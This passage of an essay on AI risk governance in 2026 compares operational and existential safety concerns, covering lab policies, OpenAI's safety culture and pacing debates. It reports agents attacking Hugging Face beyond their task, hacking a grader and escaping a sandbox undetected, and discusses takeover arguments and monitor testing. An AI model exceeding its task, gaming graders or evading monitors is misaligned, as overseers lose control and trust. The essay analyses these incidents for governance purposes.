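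This argument has some force. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives false comfort, and changing it openly is better than breaking it. But the new condition has a serious weakness, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead, and in a close race nobody has one. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause when competition was most intense and the temptation to cut corners was greatest.

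The company has since slowed down, though nothing required it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and it says no incident prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is better evidence of the company's intentions than a sentence in a policy, but outsiders can't count on the company to delay again.

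Amodei now wants the law to require what his company used to pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the delay, he argues that the size of the risk depends on choices, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. According to Mathur, Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, along with outside testing and evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Under his proposal, regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable.

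A law like this would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, since it would also bind Anthropic's US competitors. Much would depend on the wording. thezvi judged that an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

Thresholds can also change, or mean something a reader didn't expect. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company told US securities regulators it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

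Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast is also more cautious than waiting for proof. But a threshold is useful to outsiders only if they can tell what will trigger it and what the company must do next. Anthropic made the announcement while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in its prospectus, which gives Anthropic a legal reason to be accurate that a voluntary policy doesn't.

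### Safety culture at OpenAI

Even precise rules depend on people applying them when a launch is close. In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and wrote in *The Atlantic* that its culture was broken. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express.

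Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. thezvi quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, or of helping the financial system grow without collapsing.

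He also described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. If so, most staff joined after the company had made many of its safety decisions, and they depend on written records to know why a safeguard exists.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It did both in 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also pointed to its growing work with outside evaluators and to better live monitoring. Neither outlet quotes an answer to the claim about expertise, which OpenAI could rebut by stating how many such specialists it employs.

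Robinson's account is limited evidence, because it is one person's view of a large company and someone who has just resigned in protest may emphasise the worst. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who overlapped with Robinson there, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". His agreement counts for a lot because he was criticising his own employer. He agreed that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields, and said that practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

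The essay also started an argument about whether iterative deployment had been a mistake. Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to popularise the idea, said that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up the release but teaches little. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the approach a massive success and said that if further scaling is now too dangerous, iterative deployment is how the industry found out.

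Brundage's distinction is the more useful one for somebody running a release. By giving its agent 1% of chats, the retailer can learn how customers describe damaged goods, which it couldn't have found out in advance. If it launches knowing that the agent sometimes pays twice, it learns only how much the fault costs.

Experts from aviation and nuclear power know how to control changes, investigate accidents and build in redundancy, but they have no method for predicting how a new language model will behave. Their industries had decades to learn from failures of designs that changed slowly. Robinson accepts that their expertise is not enough, since he also asked for new science before companies build much more capable models, to ensure that those models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

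OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. thezvi thinks Anthropic has a stronger culture, but has met people there who seem to think running things better than their competitors will be enough.

A director or regulator can't measure a culture directly, but they can ask for records showing how many releases the challengers delayed in the past year, how many objections senior managers overruled, and whether the people who objected still work there. If ten releases in a row went ahead on schedule without an objection, it is more likely that staff had learned objecting was pointless than that all ten models were excellent.

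## How this work differs from concern about existential scenarios

The retailer can manage its refund agent well without having an opinion on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Some people who work on AI safety think that question matters more than any other. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, starts from human extinction and examines how AI could play a significant part in it and what principles might help people avoid it. An operational risk manager instead starts from a particular system and identifies the harms it could cause.

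Existential risk also includes futures in which nobody dies. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a November 2026 debate about "Handoverism". The question is whether people who build very powerful AI systems can avoid handing power to them and, if they can't, whether they should build such systems at all.

### Five points of difference

| | Operational risk management | Concern about existential scenarios |
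|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Losses and injuries of many sizes, most of which a society can recover from | Extinction, or a loss of control that people can't reverse |
| Evidence accepted | Test results, incident records and measured failure rates | Trends in capability, experiments that show a mechanism on a small scale, and arguments about what a more capable system would do |
| Time horizon | From tonight's shift to the end of the product's life | The arrival of much more capable systems, whenever that is |
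| Unit studied | One system, with its users and surroundings | A future class of systems, whoever builds them |
| Typical remedy | Fix the fault, monitor and roll back | Slow down or stop until there is good reason to think the next system is safe |

These are tendencies, and many researchers do both kinds of work. The expected wait can be short, even though people often call the existential concern "long-term". In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not. The retailer keeps its access logs for the same length of time.

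Concern about existential scenarios can also extend to systems that are not superintelligent. *ARCHES* argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human-level intelligence.

The difference in the unit studied often causes people to talk past each other. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy. Those tests are a good answer to concerns about a model the company already has, but only a partial answer to concerns about models that nobody has built.

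### The dispute over the word "speculative"

Critics often dismiss existential risk from AI as speculative. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss risk in public, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". One reply, suggested by the article's title, is that a big enough possible loss deserves attention even when it is unlikely.

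A retailer may budget for a mass leak of customer records even if it has never had one, and nobody would call that speculative, because other companies have had such leaks. A harm can be called speculative because it has no precedent or because nobody has given a believable account of how it would happen. Human extinction will always lack a precedent, but people can argue step by step about whether an account of it is believable, so critics should say which step they doubt.

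People apply the label "doomerism" to the views of anyone more worried than they are. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei criticised "doomerism", including calls for extreme action without enough evidence. Mowshowitz called this criticism a false narrative and the term a slur in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September, Amodei (2026) was complaining in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his own company had been accused of "doomerism" for its warnings.

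Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, mention a well-known survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. This figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it records what researchers believe and isn't based on a failure rate. An engineer couldn't use it to set a limit, but ignoring it completely would be reckless if the respondents knew the technology well.

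### Putting operations first

The argument for putting operations first is that AI systems already hurt people and engineers know how to find and reduce many of those harms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, show how much of this work exists. They searched two research databases for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers.

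The reviewed papers cover eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted inputs, and the next largest with lack of monitoring. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, includes research on whether an agent would accept correction, which is much closer to the existential concern.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that treating AI safety as a project about extinction drives away researchers who have other reasons to work on it. This framing could also mislead the public about what the field does and prompt people who doubt the extinction forecasts to resist safety measures in general.

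The review's search ended on November 1, 2023, and excluded most preprints, online forums and much of the AI companies' own research, where work on existential risk often appears. A search for the word "robust" will also find many papers on noise. The review therefore shows that a large practical literature exists, but not what share of all AI safety research it makes up.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species. They expect organisations to take years to adapt to AI, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies.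 If they are right, companies and regulators will have time to find and fix faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The two accounts disagree about what limits progress. Slow adoption by hospitals and shops would delay most of AI's effects on the economy, but it wouldn't delay an AI company that uses its models to build better ones.

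Operational safeguards such as logs, access limits and a working stop switch protect customers whether or not a dangerous superintelligence ever arrives. Heidy Khlaaf, whose work on hazard analysis supplied some of the basic terms for AI risk, criticizes Anthropic for neglecting such everyday risks. According to the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, she thinks the company has focused too much on future catastrophes since its first safety policy, and too little on ordinary chatbot errors.

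### Putting existential risk first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument for the opposite priority in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the fact that developers don't write a model's aims. Training adjusts the weights until the model's behaviour scores well. The resulting model may pursue something other than what its developers wanted, as in the mild case of reward hacking.

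They then consider a system far more capable than people. For almost any aim, it would do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. While it was too weak to win a conflict with its developers, it would have reason to behave well. The first time it could win would therefore be the first real test of the safeguards, and there would be nobody left to learn from a failure. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs after launch.

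The usual way of making technology safe is to learn from mistakes, which requires surviving them. Suppose a retailer's system has ten hidden faults that appear one at a time in random order. If each costs $120, the retailer pays $1,200 in total and ends up with all ten fixed. If one of the ten would bankrupt the retailer, there is a 50% chance that it appears among the first five, however well the retailer learns from the other nine.

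Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop anybody from building superintelligence, but they are more confident than their argument justifies. Each step could happen, but a system might instead acquire aims close enough to the intended ones, or developers might detect the problem while the system is still weak. Somebody who gave the argument a 10% chance of being right would still have a strong reason to slow down, but would be less sure about a worldwide ban, which is costly and hard to enforce.

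Amodei thinks that good choices by developers can make the risk of disaster very small, and rejects the idea that its probability is fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. The complaint is reasonable, because although careful work clearly reduces many risks, this doesn't prove that it can make every risk small, particularly when a system understands the safeguards better than the staff do.

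### Treating both as one subject

A third group thinks the two concerns belong together. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the review of 383 papers, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk in a separate philosophy paper. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable AI system. An accumulative one builds up through smaller harms that weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

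AI-assisted fraud might make people distrust their banks while fake evidence slows the courts and repeated cyberattacks exhaust hospitals. A country could recover from any one of these, but it might not recover from a war or a financial crisis that struck during all three. Each organisation's risk register would list only its own part of the danger, so somebody would also have to assess the combined risk.

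*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes a related approach, suggesting plausible ways in which present-day AI systems could affect existential risks from other sources. It also notes that AI could help people deal with such risks. On this view, a fault in an ordinary system can matter to humanity's survival even if the system has no aims of its own. But almost any harm could be a step towards collapse, so a useful claim of this kind has to specify which harms combine, how they do so, and what measurement would show the danger growing.

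In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reach a similar position by asking what the field should be called. They oppose limiting AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems or making it a branch of engineering. Either limit can sideline subjects such as bias, privacy and the concentration of private power.

They care about the label because it affects which researchers get funding and whom politicians consult. If a government invites only specialists in loss of control to a meeting on AI safety, nobody there may know how often benefits software wrongly rejects disabled applicants. They propose judging each effort to reduce harm on its merits. That is a good rule for deciding who gets heard, but a funder with $10 million still has to compare a likely but small harm with an unlikely but enormous one, and a shared name doesn't help with that.

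### Whether repeated failures teach anything about new ones

Aviation became safe partly because investigators could examine the wreckage after a crash. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by combining the measured rates of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve.

A developer could do the same for an agent that escapes from its test environment. Suppose the agent has to get past three barriers, and each fails in 10% of tests. If the failures are independent, the agent gets past all three in one attempt out of 1,000. But a new model may be better at getting past barriers, whereas a new valve is no more likely to stick than the old one. If the next model is three times as likely to get past each barrier, it will get past all three in 27 attempts out of 1,000.

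An increase of that size is realistic for at least one barrier, since Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's weakest sandbox undetected at more than three times the rate of earlier models.

The method can still work if the developer remeasures the barriers for each model and each model is only a little more capable than the last. It fails if capability jumps between measurements, or if a model detects the test and behaves differently.

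Amodei thinks studying current models is now worthwhile in a way it wasn't in 2023. He compares using the models of that time to learn about aligning advanced AI to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can see how such behaviour arises and try to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that even today's models differ from a dangerous superintelligence in the most important respect, because people can still stop today's models.

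Developers should study small failures because they can reveal a mechanism, such as training that rewards cheating. But developers can't use these failures to estimate a failure rate for the first model able to defeat every safeguard at once, even by multiplying the rates for weaker models.

### What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the AI newsletter writer Alberto leaves open whether the 2026 hacks were autonomous behaviour by an uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". He considers the difference irrelevant to his point that people now take AI safety problems seriously, but it matters a great deal to those who have to prevent the next incident.

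The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was both an ordinary process failure and a loss of control, because both failures were necessary for it to happen. OpenAI's own replay suggests that staff would have had time to stop the agents if the company had kept its monitors on. There would also have been no attack if the agents had kept to their assigned task, even with isolation and monitoring as bad as they were.

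The visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted look more like a process failure. Blocking access to the live internet would have prevented them, and nothing suggests the model was trying to escape supervision.

Amodei says that in July the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the grader that scored them and acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group. These actions are serious, but "devoted" is an interpretation. Training that rewards agents for a shared result could produce the same behavior without anything like loyalty. Amodei also runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, although he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents there.

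He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm as badly aligned as this one but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If agents in controlled tests are still nowhere near this ability in September 2027, that should count against his estimate of how fast the danger is growing.

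A catastrophe of that size would still be recoverable. The incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions, cooperate and get around barriers, which are all steps in the argument for existential risk. They don't show that any agent had a lasting aim of gaining power. By late November, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was reporting "loss-of-control lawsuits" against AI companies. A court may not need to determine the agents' aims in such a case if it can establish that the company was careless.

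### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Critics of the existential argument often say it distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 participants in the US in February 2024, the second had 1,500 each in the US and the UK in May, and the third had 4,800 in the US in June.

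The researchers gave some participants five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

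The results below are for participants who read the existential headlines. The adjusted *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of the headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
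| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

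This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because each participant read only five headlines. It also can't show what happens inside institutions. A company that moves 5 of its 20 testers from chatbot errors to biological weapons has fewer people looking for chatbot errors, even if its staff worry about both.

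*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The safety frameworks of the twelve companies that SaferAI scored fit this argument, since they included plans for weapons and hacking but hardly any for finding unlisted risks. But the frameworks are meant for severe risks, so they may reveal little about how the companies divide their whole budget.

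Attention to one concern can increase attention to the other as well as reduce it. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how public anger about data centres coincided with fear of misaligned agents in the late summer of 2026. People who had distrusted AI safety researchers as part of Silicon Valley joined them in calling for regulation. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow budgets, staffing and enforcement cases over several years.

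### The argument over pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On September 12, Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and having outside evaluators confirm this, rather than halting training.

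The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that AI development should slow down. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed parts of the plan, such as independent auditors, but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the government to first remove antitrust obstacles to coordination between competitors, while Altman thought companies could start without waiting.

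President Trump refused to support a slowdown and, according to Alberto, said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. If each government believes that the other will use a slowdown to catch up or get ahead, neither has much reason to slow down first.

Delay would also do harm, and Amodei's own forecasts suggest the harm could be large. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a slowdown of a year or two could cause many patients to die before a cure arrives. These possible deaths are the best reason to reject a slowdown, and they should be estimated separately, alongside the risk of catastrophe.

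A month before Amodei's essay, Fortune (2026) reported that the investor David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public.

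These objections don't show that a slowdown is unnecessary, because a self-interested person can still be right about a danger, but they are a good reason to have somebody else set the pace. *ModelTalk* also discussed whether product liability could be used instead. Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage, as the retailer can for a wrong refund. It works much less well when the damage is hundreds of billions of dollars, and not at all if nobody survives to bring a claim.

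Others concerned about existential risk think pacing AI development is far too little and want it to stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Pacing also requires a way to measure speed. On *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which outsiders could compare across companies if everyone measured it on the same text. But a small improvement in perplexity might come with a large gain in hacking ability.

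### Two decisions about one training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the computing power it used for the last one, and nobody knows what the new model will be able to do. Staff have planted 300 bad actions in agents' records, and the monitor caught them all, so its miss rate on actions like these is probably below 1%. The strongest existing model spent two weeks trying to break out of the training environment and failed. The stop switch works in 35 seconds.

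A manager who puts operations first would probably approve the training run in stages. In a 100-day run, for example, the developer could pause every ten days, test the safeguards against the latest version, and continue only if they still work. The manager would write down what score ends the run and who decides.

A reviewer who puts existential risk first would probably refuse. The tests measured how well the safeguards contain the last model, and the run is meant to produce a more capable model. Another 300 planted actions wouldn't change this reviewer's mind. The developer would need a good argument that the new model can't become capable of defeating the safeguards, or a reliable way to check what it is trying to do.

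The staged plan has a practical weakness: it leaves ten days between tests, and OpenAI's agents carried out the whole Hugging Face attack in about three. Continuous monitoring would cover the gap only if the monitor could still catch a model that has improved since the last test. Amodei's proposal would let the developer go ahead, possibly more slowly, after outside evaluators had checked the safeguards and the training process. That would satisfy the first manager more easily than the second reviewer, since the evaluators can't test the finished model in advance either.

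The two would agree that the run should be offline, the stop switch should work and outsiders should be able to see the results. But if the evidence were inconclusive, one would start the run unless a test failed, while the other would wait until somebody could put an upper limit on the danger.

Operational practice already has a rule of comparing the risk tolerance with the high end of the estimated risk. If a new model is a modest step beyond the last one, the developer may be able to estimate that high end from previous runs and go ahead in stages. But there may be no credible estimate for a run meant to produce a model that can do AI research without people. Without one, the developer hasn't shown that the risk is within its tolerance, and a manager who applies the rule strictly should refuse to start the run, even if they don't accept any forecast of extinction.
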